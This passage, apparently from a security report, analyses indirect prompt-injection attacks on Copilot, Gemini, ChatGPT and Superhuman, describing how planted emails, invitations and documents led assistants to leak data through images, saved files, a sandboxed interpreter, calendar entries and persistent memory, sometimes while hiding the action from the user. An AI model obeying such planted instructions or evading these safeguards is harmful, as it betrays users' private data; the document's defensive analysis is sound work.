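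Microsoft's probabilistic defences begin with the standing instructions that developers give a model. Developers can word these to make the model less likely to follow instructions in outside text. Microsoft adds a technique called Spotlighting, which changes the outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. The software may put a random marker before and after the text, insert a special character between its words, or encode the whole passage in a form the model can decode. In each case, the developer also instructs the model not to follow anything inside the passage. A classifier called Prompt Shields, trained on known injections in several languages, looks for hostile text before the model acts on it.

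Microsoft expects some injections to get through these defences. In separate guidance for developers, it recommends "assuming indirect prompt injection is inevitable" and designing systems to contain it. The company classes an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user didn't intend. The last layer of defence therefore matters most, because it is meant to prevent that impact.

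This layer includes limits on what Copilot may read. An organisation can attach sensitivity labels to its files and stop Copilot from summarising those with certain labels. Aim Labs believed that no administrator's setting could have prevented EchoLeak. That may be true of the attack itself, but labels could presumably have reduced the data it took. Microsoft also requires consent for some actions. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, for example, but the user has to approve and send it. Consent didn't help against EchoLeak, because nobody would think to ask permission to display an answer.

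Microsoft also blocks known methods of sending data out. When the independent researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an injection could do this through an image, the company blocked that technique deterministically. Microsoft says it always looks beyond the reported case to "the general class of issues, including variants". But Copilot was already filtering images when Aim Labs tested it, and the researchers' EchoLeak attack got through with a variant.

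### More leaks in between

Outsiders kept finding ways to get data out of Copilot. In October 2025, four months after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft's Copilot for Word had a data-leak flaw that also scored 9.3, according to *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Rehberger reported another set of flaws that year, since patched, and describes them in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. They involved features such as a preview window for web content and Copilot's memory, which retains information between conversations.

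On 7 May 2026 Microsoft disclosed three more critical flaws in Copilot products, all of which it had fixed on its own servers, according to Rewterz's *Critical Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Expose Data* (2026). SearchLeak followed in June. It combined one weakness specific to AI systems with two long-known types of website bug, according to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026).

Microsoft has a policy of publishing flaws in its online services even when customers don't need to do anything about them, and Rewterz presents the May disclosures as part of it. A company that didn't publish such flaws would have a shorter list, so this one doesn't prove that Copilot was becoming less safe. The notices do give customers little information, however. Microsoft's entry for one of the May flaws, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, addresses customer action only by stating that none is required.

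### Three exits in ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim Labs became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, the team published *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which describes three new attacks. Like EchoLeak, each began with an unopened email that Copilot retrieved into its context when the employee asked it something ordinary. Copilot again treated the attacker's instructions as part of its task, and Microsoft's injection defences blocked none of the attacks. The attacks differed in how they got the data out.

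One used images, as EchoLeak had. Copilot put private data into an image address. When the browser loaded the image, Microsoft's search service Bing fetched it and delivered the data to an outside server, as Teams had done in 2025. Bing was already on the list of approved image sources that Aim Labs published with EchoLeak.

Another used the Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files that Copilot can now create and save to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's storage services. The researchers got Copilot to save a file with a link containing private data. Microsoft's servers process such files in the background, and they followed the link while doing so. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even have to open the email") that in tests the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended. The employee didn't need to open the file and might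 not have known it existed.

The most direct route was Copilot's code interpreter, a tool that writes and runs short Python programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. The programs run in a sandbox, and according to Microsoft's documentation, no network traffic could enter or leave it. The researchers broke that isolation and had the code send data straight to an outside server. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw extended to them.

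| Exit route | CVE number | Severity (CVSS) | Date fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images fetched through Bing | CVE-2026-124115 | Not public at disclosure | 15 November 2026 |
| Files saved by Copilot | CVE-2026-124132 | Not public at disclosure | 11 November 2026 |
| Code interpreter | CVE-2026-78501 | 8.6 | 17 September 2026 |

The dates come from Faisal (2026), *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. Faisal adds that the catalogue still listed two of the three CVE numbers as "reserved", meaning their full records had not yet been published. Microsoft first scored the interpreter flaw at 7.4 and later raised the score to 8.6. It also gave the flaw its own label of "critical", though CVSS classes 8.6 as high.

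Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft therefore took between four and just over seven weeks to fix the interpreter, and roughly twelve to sixteen weeks to fix each of the other two. Until each flaw was fixed, anyone else who found it could have exploited it. Others were also looking for flaws. In early August, Rubrik Zero Labs showed that a single Word document could break out of Copilot's sandbox, according to Knight's *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (2026).

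### A demonstration, reported as a campaign

ReLeak is the name researchers at the security company Cato gave their own tests, which they reported privately to Microsoft. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) and Antipov both report that Cato knows of no affected customers or real attacks. Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026), published by TechRadar on 5 December, wrongly describes a "new ReLeak campaign" seeking to steal data from victims.

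The absence of known attacks doesn't prove that none happened. Cato can't monitor the traffic of every Copilot customer. Microsoft is better placed and might find traces of misuse, because Bing and the background file processing run on its own servers. But employees would have noticed little if an attacker had used these routes, so few victims would have come forward on their own.

### What Microsoft changed

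Microsoft has said little publicly about how it fixed EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot began to strip certain links and embedded images from incoming external content, and that the patches reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using external messages in some contexts. Excluding these messages addresses the cause more directly, since Copilot cannot follow instructions it never receives. It also makes Copilot less useful, because Copilot would miss what customers and suppliers write.

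These repairs seem to have held. In a later discussion of Copilot's protections, Microsoft says that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce reported behaviour. In ReLeak, the researchers had to find different ways to get data out, which is some evidence that Microsoft had closed the old ones properly.

The image route through Bing is the weakest part of Microsoft's record. Antipov points out that SearchLeak had used a similar channel, though the victim had to click first. Varonis published SearchLeak on 15 June 2026, and Microsoft received Cato's first report about six weeks later. An injection could still send data out through Bing, whatever Microsoft had changed in response to SearchLeak. Microsoft undertakes to fix variants along with the reported case, so it should probably have caught this one.

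The other two ReLeak exits depended on what Copilot could do by 2026. At the time of EchoLeak, Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so the researchers had to get data out through the displayed answer, and Microsoft could concentrate on the links and images there. The document and interpreter exits avoided the displayed answer. The user's browser enforces image restrictions, so they have no effect on a Microsoft server that opens a saved file minutes later, or on a Python program running in a sandbox.

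Each new ability also brings in software built for another purpose. A service that processes documents may need to follow links in them, which is usually harmless when an employee wrote the document but gives data a way out when a model wrote it on a stranger's instructions. Engineers therefore have to reconsider every service that handles Copilot's output, including those that had no security problem before. Faisal concludes that every new capability is a new route out for data. That is slightly overstated, since a feature that only changes the tone of a draft adds no obvious route, but it is a good working assumption for any feature that fetches, saves or runs something.

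### "Too little progress"

Cato's researchers conclude that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. They have an interest in that conclusion because Cato sells security products for AI applications and agents, and customers would have less reason to buy them if they believed Microsoft had the problem under control. Nexo Causal describes the team's purpose as finding weaknesses to build defences for companies.

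Still, people can check most of the evidence for the verdict without trusting Cato. Microsoft assigned the CVE numbers and repaired the flaws. Its documentation contained the promise about network traffic that turned out to be false. Rehberger, Varonis and Rubrik found other weaknesses separately, although Varonis and Rubrik also sell security products.

The verdict is most convincing about the injection itself. An unopened email could still give Copilot instructions in the summer of 2026, as it could in January 2025. But Microsoft had never promised to prevent this, and had called the risk inherent in how language models work. Microsoft's own standard is whether a successful injection leads to harm. ReLeak counts against Microsoft by that standard too, because the failures included a sandbox and an image restriction, the sort of fixed safeguards that were supposed to prevent harm when the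 model failed to resist an injection.

However, three working attacks are little evidence of how difficult they were to produce. The researchers directed AI agents that wrote test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Copilot did refuse some attempts, so it may have been harder to attack than in 2025 but still failed against a more persistent attacker. Checking this would require knowing how many attempts a working email took in each year, and Aim Labs gave no such figure for EchoLeak. In any case, real attackers can also use AI agents to make repeated attempts with little effort.

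Cato's team showed that Microsoft's defences had gaps, but this isn't evidence that Cato's own products would have stopped ReLeak. Another vendor's guardrail would face the same difficulty as Microsoft's classifier if it had to recognise a hostile email by its wording. Only Microsoft could change how its servers process a saved file.

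## Calendar invitations and shared documents read by Google's Gemini

Google's Gemini also reads calendars and shared files, so a stranger can get text to it without sending an ordinary email. An invitation can appear on a calendar before the calendar's owner has accepted it, and a document can be shared with someone who never asked for it. Between August 2025 and January 2026, researchers disclosed three sets of attacks that used these routes. As with EchoLeak in Microsoft's Copilot, the assistant read an outsider's instructions when the user asked it an ordinary question.

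### How an invitation gets onto a calendar

Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* describes three options for adding invitations. "From everyone" adds any invitation sent to the user's own address straight to the calendar. "Only if the sender is known" does this only for invitations from contacts, members of the same organisation and people the user has dealt with before, while other invitations arrive by email. The strictest option adds nothing until the user responds to the emailed invitation.

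Suppose the cleaning company follows up its quote by inviting the office manager to a site visit on Thursday. With the calendar set to add invitations "From everyone", the visit appears whether or not the manager replies. If the manager then asks Gemini what is happening on Thursday, the company's text enters Gemini's context. Gmail's spam filter may not prevent this. Mount Holyoke College's *Manage Google Calendar to block spam* warns that this setting adds an invitation even if its email went to spam.

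Google introduced the known-senders option in July 2022, according to its *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022). The option keeps strangers' invitations off the calendar, but it doesn't stop those from a colleague, a former friend or, presumably, a company the manager once replied to. A stranger's invitation still arrives as an email, which Gemini can read in Gmail. Google also warns that the option might reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts.

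Sources differ on which option is the default. Oliveira (2025), in *How to Prevent Spam Events on Your Google Calendar*, written for Brown University, gives "From everyone" as Google's default. Brown switched its own default to known senders because of a rise in "calendar phishing", in which scammers send fake events. Calendly's *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, updated in September 2026, gives the default as adding events only from people the user has interacted with. The default probably varies between accounts, so users have to check their own.

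Since 14 August 2026, administrators have been able to limit which options users may pick for adding invitations to their calendars, according to Note's *New admin controls for adding invitations to Google Calendar*. Previously they could choose a default for their organisation, but any user could override it, as Google's *Automatically add events to calendars* explains. The initial setting is still "From everyone", so an organisation gains nothing from the new controls until its administrator changes it. According to Fast Feed, the limits apply only to future invitations, and owners of personal accounts still have to choose for themselves.

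That month Google (2026) also began letting users block people in Calendar. Blocking someone removes the current event and stops new invitations from them. The feature is for Workspace customers and Workspace Individual subscribers, according to Android Authority's *Google Calendar finally lets you ban that co-worker* (2026). It should help against persistent salespeople, but it is less useful against an attacker, because the user has to notice the hostile event before asking Gemini about the calendar.

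### Documents that arrive without notice

A shared document may be even less noticeable than an invitation. The security company Noma points out in SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* that an attacker could share a Google Doc "without notification". The recipient may then have access to a file they don't know about, and an assistant that searches on their behalf can find it.

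Administrators can restrict outside collaboration to a list of approved domains, and Google has improved its reports on which Drive files are exposed to outsiders. Google presents both mainly as ways to prevent data leaks. An approved list could also reduce the number of outsiders who can share documents that the company's assistant can read, but it offers no protection if someone at an approved partner is hostile or has their account stolen.

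Gemini can read what is in Drive and Calendar even when the user is working in another application. Ask Gemini, which Google launched in its Chat application on 26 August 2026, searches Gmail, Drive and Calendar. An employee who asks it a question in a work chat could therefore bring a stranger's invitation into Gemini's context.

### Fourteen scenarios and an open window

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) describe 14 attack scenarios against Gemini on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. They reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. The work became public on 6 August, the date of the OECD's *Google Gemini AI Exploited via Calendar Invite Prompt Injection* (2025).

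The researchers put hostile instructions into invitations, emails and shared files, and tested them only on their own accounts. The instructions had no effect until the user asked Gemini about, say, the week's events. In many tests, the harmful action came only after the user had thanked Gemini for its answer. The paper calls this a "1/2-click" attack, a more accurate label than "zero-click", because the victim has to do something, but only something that people do several times a day.

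In some tests, Gemini opened the windows, turned on the boiler and switched on the lights in a researcher's home. In other tests, it deleted a calendar event or read abusive text aloud. On Android phones it could also start other apps, which the researchers used to stream video of the user over Zoom, find the user's approximate location and send the titles of six meetings to an outside server.

Google had already tried to keep the parts of Gemini separate. Gemini divides its work among agents, each with tools for one service, such as Calendar or the smart-home system Google Home. Only a central model, the orchestrator, can start an agent, and each agent's context is private. But the Calendar agent has to report what it finds to the orchestrator, and its report included the attacker's text. The orchestrator then started the Google Home agent, which it had permission to do.

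Some of the paper's 14 scenarios rest on earlier work or extrapolation. For disinformation, the paper relies on Rehberger's previous work on Gemini's memory. It extrapolates the phishing scenario from a test with an unwanted investment tip, and the self-spreading worm from a test that leaked an email's subject line. The home attacks require suitable devices. Connected lights are common, but few homes have windows that open on command.

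### How the risk ratings fell

Nassi and colleagues rated each scenario with a method adapted from a car-industry security standard. They combined the worst of four kinds of harm (financial, operational, safety and privacy) with a likelihood score, which was the average of six scores from 0 to 3. These covered the attacker's equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge and preparation time, and how much the victim had to do. Most of the attacks were rated "very likely" because they needed only a laptop, a computing graduate's skills, the victim's email address and less than a day's work.

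| Risk rating | Scenarios before mitigation | Scenarios after mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 4 | 0 |
| Very high | 2 | 0 |
| High | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | 3 | 6 |
| Low | 1 | 4 |
| Very low | 0 | 4 |

The paper gives the share rated high to critical before mitigation as 73%, but 10 out of 14 is 71%. The difference may come from counting the Zoom attack twice, since the researchers ran it through both a calendar invitation and an email.

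The ratings after mitigation are projections that assume Google would adopt safeguards Nassi and colleagues had proposed, such as stricter isolation between agents. They judged that an attacker would then need expertise in AI, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. On those assumptions, the likelihood score, which is an average of six scores, falls to 1.17, just under the cut-off of 1.2 for "unlikely". If any one of the six scores were a point higher, the average would be 1.33, and all six medium risks would become high under the paper's matrix.

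Google's own retest is better evidence. In a response printed with the paper, Google says it extended user confirmations, improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier for hostile instructions. It then reran the researchers' attacks, with many variations, and concluded that the defences were robust, but gave no figures. Google also calls the scenarios "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video and sent them to Google.

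### One document and everyone who searches

GeminiJack was a flaw in Gemini Enterprise, the platform Google sells to large organisations for searching their data and automating work. Noma disclosed it on 8 December 2025. A single document, email or invitation was enough for an attack, even if no employee opened it.

In Noma's example, an attacker shares a document about budgets, and an employee later asks Gemini Enterprise to show the company's budgets. Gemini retrieves the document because it is relevant and follows the instructions in it. As SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* explains, Gemini would answer the employee's question while also searching Gmail, Calendar and Docs for whatever the attacker had specified. The results would reach the attacker through an image that the browser loaded automatically. The attacker could have asked for documents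 mentioning salaries or legal matters, not just budgets.

According to Noma, a single GeminiJack document could affect any employee who searched for a related subject, whereas an attacker who uses email generally has to send a message to each victim. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that a company chooses in advance which sources Gemini Enterprise can search, and that these stay available for every user's queries. Each search would run with the permissions of the person asking, so a finance director's question would presumably expose more than a trainee's.

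The number of victims would depend on how many people could access the document and how often they asked about its subject. Noma demonstrated the attack but did not estimate that number. Removing the document could also be harder than deleting a suspicious email from one's own mailbox, because it may not be clear who is responsible for a stray document in a shared source.

Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* quotes Noma as saying of the leak that "no traditional security tools were triggered". That is plausible, because the employee ran a normal search and got a normal answer, and the browser fetched an image, as browsers routinely do. A company looking for malware or unusual logins would have found little.

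According to Infosecurity Magazine, Noma discovered and reported the flaw in June 2025 and Google confirmed receipt in August, while SecurityWeek dates the report to May. SC Media dates the fix to November, so the flaw stayed open for roughly five or six months after the report. The OECD's incident monitor entry, *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), records no actual harm.

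Google changed how Gemini Enterprise works with its retrieval and indexing systems. It also separated the product from Vertex AI Search, a tool for building search services, with which it had shared some underlying systems. According to Noma's report, the changes addressed the confusion between instructions and content. But Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's security research, told SC Media that Google had not disclosed the technical details and that Noma didn't know what had changed. Noma can therefore confirm that its own attack no longer works, but has less basis for saying that Google fixed the cause.

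### A leak in the form of a calendar entry

On 19 January 2026 the security company Miggo published a description of another calendar attack, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026). The attacker sent an invitation with instructions in its description. These had no effect until the user asked Gemini about their schedule, as SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* explains.

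Gemini then summarised the user's meetings, including private ones, created a new event and wrote the summary into its description. It told the user only that the time slot was free. According to Miggo's report, quoted in Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026), the attacker could see the new event "in many enterprise calendar configurations". A colleague or business partner with access to the victim's calendar could probably see it more easily than a stranger.

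Calendar's privacy control failed as a safeguard. It hides private meetings from other people, but Gemini acts on behalf of the calendar's owner, who can see everything. Once Gemini had copied the details into a new event, the original meeting's privacy setting no longer protected them.

The data stayed inside Google Calendar, in the kind of entry people often ask Gemini to create. No image loaded and no message went to an outside address, so a company could block every external image and link and still miss this leak. To catch it, software would have to compare the new event with the user's request. A question about free time doesn't call for a new event, let alone one that describes other meetings.

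Calendar attacks also depend less on guessing what the user will ask. EchoLeak's attacker had to guess, because Copilot retrieved emails by subject. Gemini scans all of a user's calendar events when they ask whether they are free on Saturday, according to Android Authority. The malicious event may have been there for weeks by then, so the user has little reason to connect Gemini's behaviour with whoever sent the invitation.

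Google confirmed Miggo's findings and fixed the flaw. The published accounts don't specify how.

### Google's five layers

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), published on 13 June 2025, sets out how the company protects Gemini. Google had trained its Gemini 2.5 models on examples of attacks so that they would be more likely to ignore hostile instructions. It then describes five further defences:

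- Classifiers look for hostile instructions in emails and files and remove the affected items before Gemini answers.
- Extra instructions around the content remind the model to do what the user asked and ignore anything else.
- Software refuses to display external images and removes suspicious links from answers.
- Gemini asks the user to confirm certain risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event.
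- A notice tells the user when Google has blocked something, with a link to an explanation.

Google tells administrators that if the classifiers flag only some of the messages as suspicious, Gemini leaves those out, answers from the rest and notifies the user that it has excluded some content. If all of them look suspicious, Gemini blocks the answer. This is sensible, because otherwise one hostile email could stop Gemini from summarising a mailbox at all.

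Google adds that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. This gives calendars only limited protection, because under the "From everyone" setting an invitation can reach the calendar even when Gmail has caught its email, as Mount Holyoke's warning shows.

Nassi and colleagues noted that the same five defences had been either ineffective or not yet in place during their study. Google thanked them by name in its post, which came almost four months after their report, so the study alone can't show how well the completed system works, and later findings are more informative.

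Google's post describes EchoLeak's method of leaking data through images as "not applicable to Gemini". It defines "Gemini" as Gemini in Workspace and the Gemini app, which leaves out Gemini Enterprise. By most accounts, Noma reported an image leak in Gemini Enterprise, called GeminiJack, that same month. Google's statement may have been accurate for the products it covered, but a company that also used Gemini Enterprise could easily have thought it applied there too. Miggo's attack did affect Gemini's work with Google Calendar, but it needed no image, so a defence against image leaks would not have stopped it.

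Miggo's finding also matters for deciding when Gemini should ask for confirmation, because creating an event that other people can read is a way to publish information. Google's example of a risky action is deleting an event. A designer might reasonably let Gemini create events without asking, since creating one looks harmless and is easy to undo. But the decision should depend on who will see the result as well as on whether the user can reverse it.

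### A bypass of the approval step

Or Yair, who wrote the invitation paper with two others, later found a way around the improved defences. The security company SafeBreach published this work on 3 June 2026 as *Gemini's Secret Affair*. Gemini's voice assistant on Android could read notifications from messaging applications such as WhatsApp and Slack, and this time the hostile text arrived in those notifications. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack could again open a victim's connected windows.

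The approval step failed. Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* (2026) describes how the attack led Gemini's safeguards to authorise actions the user had never knowingly approved. A confirmation protects people only if they understand what they are confirming, which is harder to ensure when they hear the request from an assistant than when they read it in a dialog box.

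SafeBreach reported the problem to Google in August 2025, the same month the invitation paper became public, so the improved defences had held against Yair for a few months at most. Yair already knew Gemini's weaknesses well, so this is weak evidence of how an ordinary criminal would have fared. Google patched the problem in mid-November by improving its content classifier, according to SecurityWeek. The public learned of the problem more than six months later, and SafeBreach lists no CVE number for it, according to The Hacker News. Microsoft publishes catalogue entries for Copilot flaws, so its customers can at least learn that a flaw existed, though the entries are brief.

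*Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists user confirmation among Google's deterministic defences. After Yair got past it, Google relied on a better classifier, which is a probabilistic defence. The fix may work well in practice, but it offers no guarantee against a differently worded attack.

Gavish, who works on Google's AI security team, says prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google's staff and automated programs keep attacking the company's own products, and Google pays outside researchers for new findings. It generates variations on each attack and uses them to retrain its classifiers and the Gemini models. A central policy engine lets engineers change the rules on links, confirmations and combinations of tools without waiting for that retraining.

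Google tests each improvement by running simulated attacks on applications such as Gmail and Docs with the new defence on and then off. This is a good way to measure what a defence adds, and Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often. But Google publishes neither the success rates nor the number of attempts. The only percentage Gavish gives is a 75% increase in how much synthetic attack data Google generates, which doesn't measure how many attacks succeed.

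## Outside assistants connected to a mailbox: ChatGPT and Superhuman

Microsoft and Google already store the mail that Copilot and Gemini read. People can also link their mailbox to an assistant from a company that doesn't store their mail, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The link is called a connector. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* notes that OpenAI now calls its own connectors "apps". Through a connector, a stranger's email in Gmail can influence software that runs on OpenAI's servers, where neither Google nor the user's employer can watch what it does.

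### What a connector permits

To connect Gmail, the user signs in to Google and reviews the permissions ChatGPT requests. They can leave out a whole service, such as Calendar, but must approve every permission for the services they keep, according to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*. The Gmail permission covers reading, composing and sending mail. It excludes only permanent deletion that bypasses the trash, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included*. So someone who only wants summaries also gives ChatGPT the technical ability to send email in their name.

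OpenAI adds finer controls of its own. Users can have ChatGPT ask before it reads anything, only before it changes something, or only before riskier steps. But OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* says that changing these settings doesn't revoke access users have already granted. Google's permission stays as broad as before, so the finer limits work only if OpenAI's software enforces them correctly.

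The connection lasts until the user disconnects the account or an administrator withdraws access. Google keeps the mailbox, and OpenAI holds whatever ChatGPT has copied into conversations or saved to its memory. OpenAI says an ordinary connection doesn't create a personal index of the mailbox, so ChatGPT fetches what it needs for each request. Disconnecting doesn't delete old conversations or saved memories, which the user has to delete separately. OpenAI schedules deleted chats for permanent removal within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations.

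ChatGPT can also read mail without being asked each time. According to OpenAI, eligible users can set up a task that runs whenever a new Gmail message arrives, and can limit it to certain senders or subjects. If the task reaches an action that needs approval, it pauses until the user reviews it.

### ShadowLeak: a leak from OpenAI's servers

Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that OpenAI launched in February 2025, works through large amounts of material to answer complex questions. Users can include their Gmail among its sources. That September, the security company Radware (2025) disclosed ShadowLeak, a flaw that let an outsider steal data from a user's mailbox by sending the user an email.

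According to Insurance Journal (2025), Radware's researchers tested this by sending themselves an email with hidden instructions to search the inbox for personal information, such as full names and addresses, and pass it to a web address they controlled. Deep Research followed the instructions. The attack got past OpenAI's control over where the agent could send data after reading private mail.

Deep Research runs on OpenAI's servers, where it fetches the mail from Google, reads it and contacts outside websites. The user's device sends the question and displays the finished report, but the stolen data never passes through the device or an employer's network. The employer's firewall therefore can't block or record the transfer, and security software on the laptop has nothing to examine. Google would presumably have noticed only an approved application reading mail, as the user had asked it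 to.

EchoLeak was a little easier to observe, because the employee's own browser requested the image that carried the data, and an employer could in principle have found that request in its records. With ShadowLeak, only OpenAI could see the whole sequence. Pascal Geenens, Radware's director of threat research, told Insurance Journal that a company "wouldn't even know information was leaving".

Radware called ShadowLeak zero-click, but the user still had to ask Deep Research to go through the inbox. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a 2025 attack, reported by outside researchers, that worked 50% of the time when the user asked for research into that day's emails about a new-employee process. This is probably ShadowLeak, since it also used an email to get names and addresses out of an inbox through Deep Research. The user's request told the agent to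 read and check every relevant source, which helped the attacker, so the attack might have failed more often with a narrower request. Even so, 50% is a high success rate for an attack that only requires sending an email.

### ZombieAgent: memory and spread

In January 2026, Radware (2026) published a second attack on ChatGPT, ZombieAgent, which began in the same way. It got past the restrictions OpenAI had introduced after ShadowLeak and could again take data from OpenAI's servers. Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* lists Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub (a service for storing software code) among the connected accounts at risk.

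ZombieAgent could also persist after a conversation ended. ChatGPT has a Memory feature, on by default, that stores information about the user for later conversations. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI normally prevents ChatGPT from using Memory and connectors in the same chat, but ZombieAgent got around this restriction. If the user shared a file containing the attacker's instructions, ChatGPT saved rules from it in memory. From then on, every time the user sent a message, ChatGPT followed instructions in an email from the attacker. It also recorded sensitive information the user mentioned. Radware calls ZombieAgent zero-click, but this part of it required the victim to share a file.

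Persistence makes an attack harder to clean up. Disconnecting Gmail doesn't delete ChatGPT's saved memories, so a user who disconnected it might not realise that the attacker's rules were still there and could work again if they reconnected the account. To remove the rules, the user would have to look through the memories and recognise an entry that didn't belong.

ZombieAgent's other addition was a way to spread. Radware warns that it could pass from one mailbox to the victim's contacts, so that a single email could start a "worm-like campaign" inside a company and beyond it. Radware describes this as a possibility, not something that has happened. A copy would do nothing in a mailbox that no vulnerable assistant read, so its reach would depend on how many of the victim's contacts had connected one. Requiring users to approve each outgoing email should also slow the spread, if they read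 what they approve.

OpenAI responded by stopping the agent from opening links from emails, except certain publicly known ones, according to Particle.news. This is a deterministic defence in Microsoft's terms, but it makes the assistant less useful because people often want it to follow links from customers or colleagues.

### Superhuman: forty emails in one answer

Superhuman makes an email program with a built-in AI assistant. The writing-software company Grammarly acquired it in 2025, and the combined business now sells several AI products under the Superhuman name. The security company PromptArmor examined these products after the acquisition. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a user asking the assistant to summarise mail from the past hour, which included an unopened email containing hostile instructions. While answering, the assistant sent the contents of other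 emails to the attacker.

PromptArmor obtained the full text of several sensitive emails in a single answer, including financial, legal and medical information. In another test, one answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails. The request was ordinary and narrow, but to summarize the past hour's mail, the assistant has to read anything a stranger sent during that hour.

The list of approved image sources failed as a safeguard, as it had in EchoLeak. Superhuman had approved a Google domain that anyone can also use to collect data from other people. Willison identifies this as the root cause in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*. Unlike in ShadowLeak, the request came from the user's browser, and PromptArmor found the stolen text in the user's network records. An employer might still have overlooked it because traffic to Google is so common in an office.

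PromptArmor found a separate leak in the email program's web search, which could open any URL, so the leak didn't depend on the approved list. It also tested Superhuman Go, an assistant that reads web pages and connects to services such as Gmail and Outlook. A user viewing a page of customer reviews asked Go whether anything in their email would help respond to the bad ones. Instructions hidden on the page led Go to leak financial figures from the mailbox.

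Grammarly's document editor had a similar weakness with images, but PromptArmor considered it much less serious. Its assistant appeared to process only the open document and the user's questions, so it would rarely handle a stranger's text and private data together. That supports Willison's argument about combining the two, since much the same programming error was minor in one product and major in another.

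### How long the repairs took

| Case | Reported | Repaired | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025; OpenAI confirmed it on 3 September | No evidence of any |
| ZombieAgent | After the ShadowLeak repair | 16 December 2025 | No named victims |
| Superhuman, first findings | 5 December 2025 | Features disabled on 8 December; fixes on 9 and 18 December | None reported |
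| Superhuman, later findings | 5 January 2026 | 11 January 2026 | None reported |

The August date for the ShadowLeak repair comes from *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), by Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT. If that date is right, OpenAI took about seven weeks to repair the flaw, and Radware waited another month for confirmation. ZombieAgent got around that repair, so Radware presumably reported it after the repair was made, and OpenAI would have taken at most about four and a half months to fix it.

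Superhuman responded far more quickly. PromptArmor sent its report on a Friday night, and on Monday morning the company escalated it and switched off the vulnerable features. Customers temporarily lost those features but were no longer exposed while engineers worked on a proper fix. PromptArmor ranks the response among the best it has seen for an AI flaw. A similar suspension at OpenAI would have inconvenienced a great many people, since ChatGPT had 5 million paying business users in August 2025. The number of users is a reason to hesitate, but it also means that more mailboxes were at risk in the meantime.

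Geenens said in January that attackers were "already exploiting" the blind spot created by agents running in the cloud. Radware's announcement gives no example, and the company sells security products, so this is weak evidence of real attacks. As with ReLeak, the lack of known victims doesn't prove there were no attacks, and in this case only OpenAI could look for traces of misuse.

### A conversation that opened the mailbox

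On 9 September 2026, news outlets reported another ChatGPT flaw, which OpenAI had already fixed. *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* (Divya, 2026) explains that Check Point Research, part of a security company, hid instructions in a shared ChatGPT conversation rather than an email. A prompt written by someone else or a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that a user has set up for a particular purpose) could also contain them. If the victim had connected Gmail, data from it could end up in the attacker's own ChatGPT account.

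The isolation between accounts was the safeguard that failed. According to Allan (2026), in *Sikkerhedshul i ChatGPT* ("Security hole in ChatGPT"), ChatGPT answered the victim's question normally, and the only visible sign was a small label reading "Talked to Gmail". The label appeared only after ChatGPT had read the mail. A user who had asked about something else might have found the label odd, but few people would take it as a warning of theft.

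The victim had to open the conversation and send a message, so this wasn't a zero-click attack. Once Gmail is connected, hostile text from anywhere ChatGPT reads may be able to reach the mailbox, so even a perfect filter on incoming email would not have prevented this leak. Check Point had also described a leak from the environment where ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had found the underlying problem itself and finished fixing it on 20 February, according to Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026).

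### How far OpenAI thinks the problem can be solved

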